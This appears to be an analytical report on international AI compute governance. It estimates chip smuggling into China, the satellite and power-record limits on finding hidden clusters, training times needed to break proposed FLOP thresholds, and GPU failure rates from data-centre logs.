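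Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, a method it took from CNAS, which made the first of these estimates. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, give a total of roughly 118,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI guesses that 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers that a reporter could find, which raises the total to about 144,000. The simulation allows for a few very large sellers, which pushes the result higher.

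Less was reported about the number of sellers in 2025, so the simulation assumes a wider range for that year, from 20 to 200. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States was restricting the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips in those months, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million worth.

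For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The volume per seller is the most uncertain input, because its upper end is almost 60 times its lower end. The method may also count some chips twice. If a wholesaler sells a chip to a shop and the shop sells it to a company, the chip is included in both sellers' volumes.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The quantities on offer implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. In the same year, the founder of a Chinese start-up independently guessed there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. CNAS calls the listings data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers may well advertise chips they don't have. Still, both figures make a total of only a few thousand look unlikely.

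### How the two routes become one estimate

Epoch AI combines the routes by averaging their simulated totals, with more weight on the diversion route because it includes court cases with specific quantities. The result, 660,000, is closer to the resale route's 700,000 than to the diversion route's 530,000, even though the diversion route has more weight. This is because both routes occasionally produce very large totals, and averaging a very large total with an ordinary one still gives a large number, which raises the median.

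Averaging also narrows the interval. The combined lower end of 290,000 is higher than the lower end of either route alone, because the simulation rarely draws a low total from both at once. This is reasonable if the two routes have different sources of error, and to a fair extent they do, since one depends on a guess about detection and the other on a guess about sellers. But both rely on reporting from the same few years, and the chips that the *Financial Times* saw on sale may include some from the Supermicro servers.

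Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000 H100e. If the totals from the diversion route follow a lognormal distribution, which fits the published figures well, then based on that route alone there would be about a one-in-five chance that the true total is below 300,000. "Very likely" would be fairer than "almost certain".

### Comparison with CNAS and ChinaTalk

CNAS published its estimate in June 2025. It covered only 2024 and had a median of about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025 after the Supermicro indictment and arrived at a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e. In H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets, the three compare as follows:

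| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

(The medians for single years need not add up to the median for the total.)

Much of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers brought in. CNAS estimated the number of chips, and Epoch AI converted that to 103,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), fewer than the number of chips because about a third were A100s, an older and slower model. ChinaTalk used the same chip count but assumed nearly all were as fast as an H100. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips, 30% more than ChinaTalk's 216,000. Its estimate of their computing power is over 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, because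 it thinks about half were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s.

The three estimates agree mostly because they share evidence and assumptions, so their agreement is weak confirmation. ChinaTalk took its whole 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI's resale route uses the CNAS assumptions about sellers. All three also depend heavily on the same few newspaper investigations.

The estimates are also sensitive to single news stories. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment, although the indictment concerned past events and the actual amount of smuggling had not changed. Another large case could easily move the estimates by a similar amount.

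A more independent check comes from two ChinaTalk analysts. One counted chips, while the other, Nick Corvino, estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its AI models. They compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. This agreement mildly supports the estimate of China's total, but it doesn't help much with estimating smuggling. The range around the total is so wide that the total would stay within it even if the smuggled part were zero or twice the estimate.

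### Public records and cases since April 2026

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for smuggled chips in Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data instead of modelling the trade. In September, C4ADS (2026) reported that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total.

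At around $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain only about 450 chips. That is a tiny fraction of any of the estimates, but it doesn't contradict them, because C4ADS counted only chips that available documents named explicitly and thinks its figures almost certainly understate the true volume. Its records are most useful as evidence about the buyers. Most of these institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

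A fraud case in Singapore has grown since Epoch AI made its list. In 2025 CNAS described it as involving three suspects and $390 million worth of servers, which is the combined value of the Aperia and Li Ming entries in the table. Hsiao's *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Singapore added charges against four people and charged four companies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that a fifth person, the director of another firm, faced 41 charges on 13 November over 917 servers. At eight chips per server, a common design, those servers would hold about 7,300 chips, though some of these may already be in the earlier figures. The charges concern false statements made to obtain the servers, so even convictions would not establish how many chips reached China.

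The newest case involves servers reportedly found in China. On 30 November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte announced that their serial numbers matched servers it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). The system contained 72 Blackwell chips and had served as collateral for a loan of about $14 million in Shanghai, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026). Serial numbers evidently let a manufacturer identify a server's last lawful buyer, but only after somebody has found the server.

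None of these cases is large enough to change the estimate much. It matters more that the estimate stops at the end of 2025. If smugglers brought in as much in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates for 2025, they would have added nearly half a million H100e, for a total of more than 1.1 million. The amount smuggled in 2026 could also be much lower, because the authorities have disrupted several big operations and US rules now let Chinese companies apply to buy some stronger chips legally, which may reduce demand for smuggled ones.

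### Where the chips went

These methods estimate how many chips entered China but reveal very little about what happened to them afterwards. Court files usually record the hardware's movement only as far as a front company or broker. Reporters can sometimes get a seller to describe an order, but few sellers name the customer. The few known buyers include universities and an electrical appliance maker that ordered the 2,400 chips from William.

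How the chips are grouped matters more to inspectors than the exact total. If most of the 660,000 H100e were sold in orders of 200 or 300 chips, they may now be in well over a thousand places, and few of the owners could train a large model alone. If a handful of companies bought most of them, there could be several clusters with tens of thousands of chips each. The estimates fit either case. Even the appliance maker's order of 2,400 H100s would be enough to break the strictest proposed limit, since those chips running at full speed could perform 10^24 operations in about five days.

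No one knows how many of the smuggled chips still work. ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have burnt out, and Epoch AI's figure also counts all the chips that arrived. Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one.

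## Detection tests and calculation: how large a hidden cluster could be and what it could do

A cluster outside control is a threat only if its owner can finish a forbidden job before someone finds the cluster. Researchers have done a little testing of how large a site must be to stand out in satellite images, and the time the job would take can mostly be calculated.

### What satellite images and power records can find

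In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (MW) in his sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. At about a kilowatt for each H100 and its share of the server, 10 MW corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100e. (At CoreWeave's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it would be closer to 7,000.)

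Four misses are weak evidence for the detection limit. A program that recognises half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues reach a similar figure by judgement. They think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

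Large sites stand out mainly because of their cooling. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, along with backup generators and substations, when it identifies AI data centres from above. A site with 10,000 H100e usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The building can be only around 2,000 square metres, which is unusually small for one with this equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of other commercial buildings.

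Air-cooled chillers like those used in hospitals, hotels and supermarkets are enough to cool a cluster of 1,000 H100e. A cluster of 100 H100e fits into a 12-metre container and needs only the kind of packaged air-conditioning unit that 43% of American commercial buildings have. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but this doesn't help much when the cooling equipment is ordinary, and a state can refuse to let foreign aircraft in.

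Electricity records have the same weakness. An AI cluster draws steady power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But a steady 10 MW load could also be a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could conceivably visit every data centre above 10 MW. At 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100e, they would also have to consider millions of ordinary businesses with refrigerators or telephone equipment that run all night. Inspectors would also need the electricity companies' help, whereas they can use satellites without anyone's permission.

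Finding a data centre in a country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. If a program mistook one ordinary building in a hundred for a data centre, a search through a million buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms. Epoch AI, which maps the world's largest AI data centres from satellite images and permits, usually starts with a news report or document that points to a location. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. A 100 MW site could hold about 100,000 H100e. Most owners of these sites aren't hiding anything, and a government with access to permits and sales records should find far more of them than a small research group can.

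The detection limit is a limit on electrical power, so how much computing power fits below it depends on the chips. It would take about 67,000 H20s to match 10,000 H100e, and a cluster of that size would draw far more than 10 MW. A chip that does twice as many operations per watt as an H100 doubles the computing power that fits below the limit. As the stock shifts towards newer, more efficient chips, the same satellite search will therefore miss clusters with more computing power.

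### When a state hides the site

The 10,000 figure applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is actively hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They did not base this range on a test, and they describe the uncertainty as large. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly says that satellite and infrared images could help to find hidden data centres, especially when combined with inspections of suspicious sites, but that a site with strong operational security would be hard to find this way.

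The AI Futures Project, which published *Plan A*, a scenario for an agreement between the United States and China, estimated that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the agreement. The estimate comes from a passage that a reader quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*. That would be 45,000 to 630,000 of the 45 million H100e that the world will have at the end of 2026. The group's median is 1.5 million H100e, which is consistent with its range only if the world has more than 100 million H100e by the time of the agreement. The median also doesn't account for the chance that somebody detects the diversion.

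Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the same research as an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 45 million H100e is 675,000. These are totals for a whole country and could be spread over many buildings, whereas the range of 10,000 to 100,000 is for a single site.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on a search for buildings, because secret sites are so hard to find. This is good advice for new chips, but inspectors may have no trail to follow for a chip bought years ago and never declared. In that case, the size of the building that houses it matters again.

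### How long a forbidden run would take

The time that a cluster needs to reach a training threshold is:

time in seconds = threshold in FLOP ÷ (number of H100e × 10^15)

The 10^15 is the number of operations one H100 performs per second at half of its 8-bit peak, an assumption Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic". This rate equals the chip's full 16-bit speed, so a project that trained in 16 bits at half of peak would need twice as long. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* uses a similar rate. It calculates that 27 million H100e could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, or 1.3 × 10^15 per second each.

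For example, 10,000 H100e perform 10^19 operations per second. They reach 10^24 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or 1.2 days, and 10^27 FLOP in about 3.2 years. Other combinations give:

| Cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 2 years | 20 years | 1,980 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.2 days | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 116 days |
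| 660,000 H100e | 25 minutes | 4.2 hours | 18 days |

The table's shortest times, of a few hours or less, mean only that computing power would not be the obstacle. Nobody could train a large model in 25 minutes, however many chips they had, because each training step needs the result of the one before. The table also covers only one successful run, whereas a real project uses a lot of computing power on experiments and failed attempts.

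The last row uses Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China and assumes that somebody could gather and connect them all, which nobody has shown to be possible. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the general point about China's chips: "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are."

Even a single order of 200 or 300 chips, the size one Chinese seller described, could be enough to break the strictest rule. In one room, 250 H100s would take about six and a half weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP and 127 years to reach 10^27.

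### What the proposed thresholds require

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits above which different proposals would impose a ban. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 10^25. The highest limit, 10^27, appears in both *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*.

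The formula also works backwards, to give the smallest cluster that inspectors must be able to find. Suppose that a secret project could run for a year before anybody noticed it:

| Proposal | Banned above | Cluster that gets there in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 32 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 320 H100e |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 32,000 H100e |

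If satellites can reliably find unconcealed sites of 10,000 H100e, they could enforce the two loose limits against such sites with some margin. They would be almost useless for the other two limits, because a building that houses 32 or even 320 H100e looks like any other air-conditioned building. In a year, 10,000 H100e can perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so that is roughly the lowest threshold that satellites alone could enforce.

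With 10,000 hidden H100e, a government could break the 10^24 limit more than 300 times in a year, but it would need more than three years to break the looser 10^27 limit once. A cluster of 100,000 H100e, at the upper end of what a state might hide, would reach 10^27 in under four months. So if Koopmanschap and Barten are right about concealment, none of the four proposals is safe from a determined government.

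The loose proposals also have lower limits, above which a developer needs a licence. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both require one for training above 10^25 FLOP, which 1,000 H100e could reach in 116 days. They also require licences for clusters capable of at least 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second respectively, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. An unlicensed cluster of 100 chips would be as hard for inspectors to find as under a stricter agreement, but missing one would do less damage to a loose agreement's main purpose.

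A loose threshold is easier to enforce but not necessarily better, because it might permit what the agreement exists to prevent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, chose 10^24 FLOP over 10^26 out of caution, even though its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000 chips.

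But a training run that breaks a strict threshold won't necessarily produce a dangerous model. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP with today's methods would most likely produce a model weaker than those anyone can already use. That could change as methods improve. *Keep the Future Human* allows for this by letting its proposed agency lower the limit, but inspectors would then have to find smaller clusters.

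### The dispute over 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues would also cap any cluster outside monitored facilities at 16 H100e. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cap would affect few private individuals but many companies and university departments.

One critic objected in an online discussion that the limit is too low. The largest training runs of the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At half of their 16-bit peak, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to do that much computation, far longer than any agreement is likely to last. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the critic saw no need to keep people so far below them. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years to match those runs, so the critic suggested 64 as the limit.

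Some of this disagreement is about number formats. Training in 8 bits is twice as fast, so the critic's test (50 years to match the frontier) would give a limit of 32 chips. The larger disagreement is over what the limit has to prevent. The critic wanted to keep small clusters from matching the frontier, but MIRI wants to keep them from reaching 10^24 FLOP, a target 500 times smaller. By MIRI's calculation, 16 H100s would get there in 730 days, longer than any training run so far, which might give somebody time to notice. A cluster of 64 would get there in six months. Anyone who accepts the 10^24 threshold therefore has good reason to want a limit close to 16, so people who find that limit absurd are probably objecting to the threshold.

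MIRI defends the threshold partly with algorithmic progress. It cites research finding that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and says that more recent data suggest a much faster rate. It expected an agreement to take effect one or two years later. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what took between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI was writing, still more than 50 times below the frontier the critic had in mind. At a tenfold rate, the gain over two years would be a factor of 100, which covers much more of the gap. Algorithmic progress before the agreement therefore justifies part of the margin, and the rest is deliberate caution.

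The period after the agreement starts is harder to judge. Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods. If the ban worked, 16 H100s would remain as harmless as the critic says. If progress continued in secret at the threefold rate, in less than six years 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as 5 × 10^26 FLOP did at the start. The critic's argument depends on a research ban that may be even harder to enforce than the limit on chips.

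A weaker point in Scher and colleagues' proposal, mostly overlooked in this dispute, is the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. A legal cluster of sixteen H100s could break this rule in 72 days, provided that the model and everything needed to train it fit into the cluster's memory.

A limit at either size would be difficult to enforce. MIRI concedes that a 16-H100 cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because lower limits would be even less feasible, though they say the limit might have to drop to 8. Raising it to 64 would exempt more small owners but wouldn't make hidden clusters much easier to detect. A cluster of 64 H100s draws less than 100 kilowatts, so inspectors would still depend on sales records, declarations and informants.

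### Running models that are already public

Training thresholds don't restrict the use of models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many are open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. The agreement would let people keep using them because Scher and colleagues think preventing this isn't feasible.

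The number of chips needed depends partly on how much memory the model takes up. A large example is Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It uses different parameters for different tokens, so all 2.8 trillion have to be in memory. At 4 bits each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes (GB). The files come to 1,561 GB, according to the cloud company Spheron, because Moonshot AI stores some parts of the model at higher precision.

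An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the files alone would fill 19.5 chips. Twenty chips are still not enough in practice, because the software splits the model into equal parts. The number of chips has to divide evenly into both the model's 96 attention heads (components that relate different parts of a text to each other) and its internal width of 7,168, so it can only be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Sixteen H100s have only 1,280 GB, so one copy needs 32. Hyperstack, another cloud company, used 32 H100s and had the model running eleven minutes after launch, on chips that rented for $64 an hour.

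Other chips give different numbers:

- A user report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes one copy running on 16 H200s, which have much more memory than H100s.
- vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from a project that makes software for running models, reports up to 370 tokens per second for a single user on 16 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. At 2.5 H100e for each Blackwell chip, that is about 40 H100e.
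- Moonshot AI itself recommends 64 or more chips, according to SemiAnalysis. This is a recommendation for deployment, and the smaller set-ups show that it isn't a minimum.

The H200 report shows why the draft agreement limits memory as well as speed. Sixteen H200s come to about 16 H100e, so under a speed limit alone they could go unmonitored. But they have 2,256 GB of memory, and Scher and colleagues would cap an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s. They included the cap to prevent secret training across many small clusters, but it would also bar anyone from holding a full copy of Kimi K3 in an unmonitored cluster's memory, even though the agreement permits using the model.

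Smaller models fit easily under both limits. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times what the agreement would allow for a new model. Its roughly 120 billion parameters take up about 60 GB at 4 bits each, so a single H100 can hold them.

Scattered chips are far more useful for running models than for training them, because separate copies don't have to exchange data. An order of 200 or 300 H100s is enough to run six to nine copies of Kimi K3, and each copy can serve several users at once. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could run about 300 copies. If the 660,000 smuggled H100e were all ordinary H100s in groups of at least 32, they could run around 20,000 copies without anyone bringing them together.

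China's H20s are more useful here than their H100e figure suggests. Thirty-two of them count as only about 5 H100e, but they could hold Kimi K3 too. All 1.5 million together have enough memory for more than 45,000 copies.

The risk from hidden chips running released models depends on what those models can do. MIRI wrote that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the sense that concerned it, and if that remains true of the open ones, hidden chips that run them are tolerable. But MIRI also worried about models that can do AI research. If many people had such models, a ban on that research would be harder to verify, and the ban is supposed to stop a given number of FLOP from becoming more dangerous every year. A government that could not train a frontier model on its hidden chips might still run thousands of copies of a released model on them and have the copies look for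 better training methods.

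## Failure records: how long AI chips keep working

Hidden chips would be a much smaller problem if they wore out within a year or two. Records from large computing centres don't support the common claim that data-centre chips last only one to three years. However, these records cover faults better than dead chips, so the true rate of loss is quite uncertain.

### The source of the claim

A chip in constant heavy use would last three years at most, according to an unnamed person quoted in Shilov's 2024 article *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia makes.) Shilov took the quote from a social media post by an investor who calls himself Tech Fund. The unnamed person was supposedly a principal AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, but Shilov could not verify the person's identity.

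Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, found similar screenshots in the investor's other posts, credited to Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. The quote probably came from one of these paid interviews, where people who sound confident are more likely to get further work. Even if the architect is genuine, the quote is an opinion without failure data. The architect may also have confused how long a chip physically lasts with the one or two years it stays competitive at the frontier. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* distinguishes the two.

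### Meta's training logs

The best-known failure log is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a large model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, 419 unexpected problems interrupted the training. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory.

Running 16,384 chips for 54 days comes to about 2,420 chip-years, so 220 faults are about 9% per chip per year. Shilov gives the same 9% in the article that carried the three-year claim. Including some rarer kinds of GPU fault raises the count to 268 and the rate to 11%. (Meta's table gives the 148 faults as 30.1% of the total, but they are 35%. The counts add up correctly, so the percentage is probably the mistake.)

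If 95% of chips died within three years at a steady rate, Meta would have lost more than 2,000 in those 54 days. Its actual losses rule out a steady rate anywhere near the architect's figure. But Meta's H100s were fairly new, so chips could still work well for two years and then fail in large numbers.

The 9% figure is probably too high as an estimate of permanent losses, because an interruption means that the job stopped, and the chip often works again afterwards. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how chips recover on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia chips. Each chip's memory has spare rows, and when a row fails, the chip substitutes a spare. If no spares are left for that part of the memory, the chip reports a failure, and engineers replace chips that do this repeatedly. Resetting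 the chip or rebooting the server clears many other faults.

Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days. More than three chips may have died, because automated systems handled the other interruptions, and such systems can swap a server containing a dead chip for a spare server.

The failure rate appears lower in a newer log from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. Of 678 interruptions, 155 came from GPU memory and 50 from faulty GPU computation. With eight chips per server, these GPU faults amount to about 3% per chip per year. Another 122 interruptions came from devices on the servers' internal data connections, and some of these devices were GPUs. Counting all 122 as GPU faults would raise the rate to 5%.

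One bad machine can inflate a count. In the same log, 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from just seven servers. But 3% may also be too low, because Meta now isolates malfunctioning GPUs aggressively, and the log doesn't include chips removed before they interrupt a job.

### Records from older chips

Meta also ran two research clusters with 24,000 of the older A100s in total. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) analysed 11 months of data from them in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one 2.34, counting failures of every kind, including network and file-system problems. On the larger cluster the rate varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 over the year, and for part of that time the main cause was a software bug. An annual rate estimated from a short log can therefore be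 very misleading.

The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from late 2012 to 2 August 2019, according to *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* describes failures among its 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. At first about one failed each week, or 0.3% a year. Failures began to rise in July 2015, and at the peak Titan was losing 12 servers a day, each with one GPU, which is an annual rate of 23%.

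The cause was a manufacturing defect on the card that carried the chip, not in the chip itself. The operators couldn't easily repair the cards, so by July 2017 they had replaced about 9,500 of them. The remaining old cards then failed at about five a day (20% a year), compared with one a day (4% a year) for the new ones.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) counts 4,220 failures among 19,319 of Titan's older GPUs, or 22%, many of them at around three and a half years. One defective part caused that cluster and most of the chips never failed, so the record only slightly resembles the sudden wear-out that the architect's claim would need. The 22% understates how many chips would have failed if left in place, because the operators removed thousands of cards before they could fail.

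Goedecke cites survival curves for the GPUs at the bottom of Titan's cabinets, where the cold air came in. Over 95% survived three years, and in the best positions more than 90% survived six. These figures may also be too high. Survival rates are usually calculated as if removed chips would have failed at the same rate as similar chips left in place, but Titan's operators deliberately removed the chips most likely to fail according to Nvidia's model.

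Other evidence for long lives is less detailed. Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, said on 3 February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). Nvidia began making A100s in 2020, so the oldest could have been almost six years old. But a server can stay in service after technicians have replaced several of its chips, so a fair number of Amazon's A100s could have failed. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, but this doesn't show how many of the original chips have survived either.

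Summit, Titan's successor, ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke found no evidence that its operators had to buy a second full set. This counts against a three-year limit on chip life, but 10% or 20% of the chips could have failed and been replaced with spares.

### Early data on Blackwell

Failure data on Blackwell chips are still sparse. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 B200 chips in a South Korean cluster over 55 days in 2025. Nvidia's software recorded a GPU fault code for ten of the 17 failure events. Those ten faults work out to a rate of 13% a year, but with so few, the true rate could easily be half or nearly double that.

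The standard remedy for each of those ten faults was to restart the job, reset the chip or reboot the server, so it's possible that none of the chips failed permanently. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times that operators kept a server out of a job.

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks were unreliable early on, with downtime caused by their backplanes, the hardware that links the chips. Such faults could keep a hidden cluster from working without destroying any chips. No Blackwell chip has been in use long enough to show how it ages.

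### How fast the stock would shrink

If chips fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs or replaces them, the number left is:

stock remaining = initial stock × (1 − annual loss)^years

At 9% a year, 62% of the chips would still work after five years, because 0.91^5 is 0.62. The table compares this with 3%, the rate from Meta's newer log, and 20%, the rate for Titan's old cards after 2017:

| Annual loss | Left after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
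|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 9% | 75% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 3 years |

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. Between 216,000 and 567,000 of these would still work five years later. In the 3% and 9% rows, every logged fault is counted as a dead chip, so those rows probably overstate the losses for well-maintained chips.

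Whether chip failures help a regime depends mostly on its training threshold. After losing 20% of its chips a year for five years, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e would need 3.5 days instead of 1.2 to reach the strictest proposed threshold, 10^24 FLOP, which makes no practical difference. At 9% a year, the cluster would take about 61 years to shrink to 32 H100e, which can still reach 10^24 FLOP in a year.

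Failures matter more for a threshold of 10^27, which 32,000 H100e would take a year to reach. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would fall below that size after about 12 years if 9% of its chips failed each year, five years at 20%, or 37 years at 3%.

These calculations assume a constant failure rate, but Titan's was far from constant. If a hidden stock consisted mostly of one model with a similar defect, it could lose very few chips for years and then many at once, though a regime can't count on this.

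The formula also leaves out how chips depend on each other. If 9% of chips fail each year, only about 2% of eight-chip servers would still have all their chips working after five years. The owner could replace failed chips with working ones from other servers, which takes skill but keeps most of the computing power usable.

### Use, cooling and repair outside control

Nearly all these records come from professional data centres, and hidden chips may run in easier or harder conditions. Lighter use probably helps chips last longer. At Meta's research clusters, technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often on the larger cluster as on the smaller one. Both were busy more than 80% of the time, so Kokolis and colleagues suggest that the larger cluster's jobs may have put more load on the GPUs. A government that kept chips mainly for a future emergency could leave them switched off, but these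 logs don't measure how well chips survive years of storage.

Poor cooling shortens a chip's life. Zimmer and colleagues report that heat was the main contributor to Titan's failures. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), which covers more than 100,000 chip-years, also found that reliability depended on how well the machine got rid of heat. *SSH-Net* (2026) reanalyses the Titan data and finds lower survival in the top cage of each cabinet than in the bottom one, even though the chips were in the same building with the same maintenance staff. Chips in a basement with improvised air conditioning could easily fare worse, especially H100s, which use about 700 watts each.

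Smuggled chips also have no manufacturer's warranty. Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU within the first three years, but it can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China. This could turn some repairable faults into permanent losses. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% *per month* in its AI clusters, many of which needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). (Those rates cover hardware in general, so they aren't comparable with the chip rates above.)

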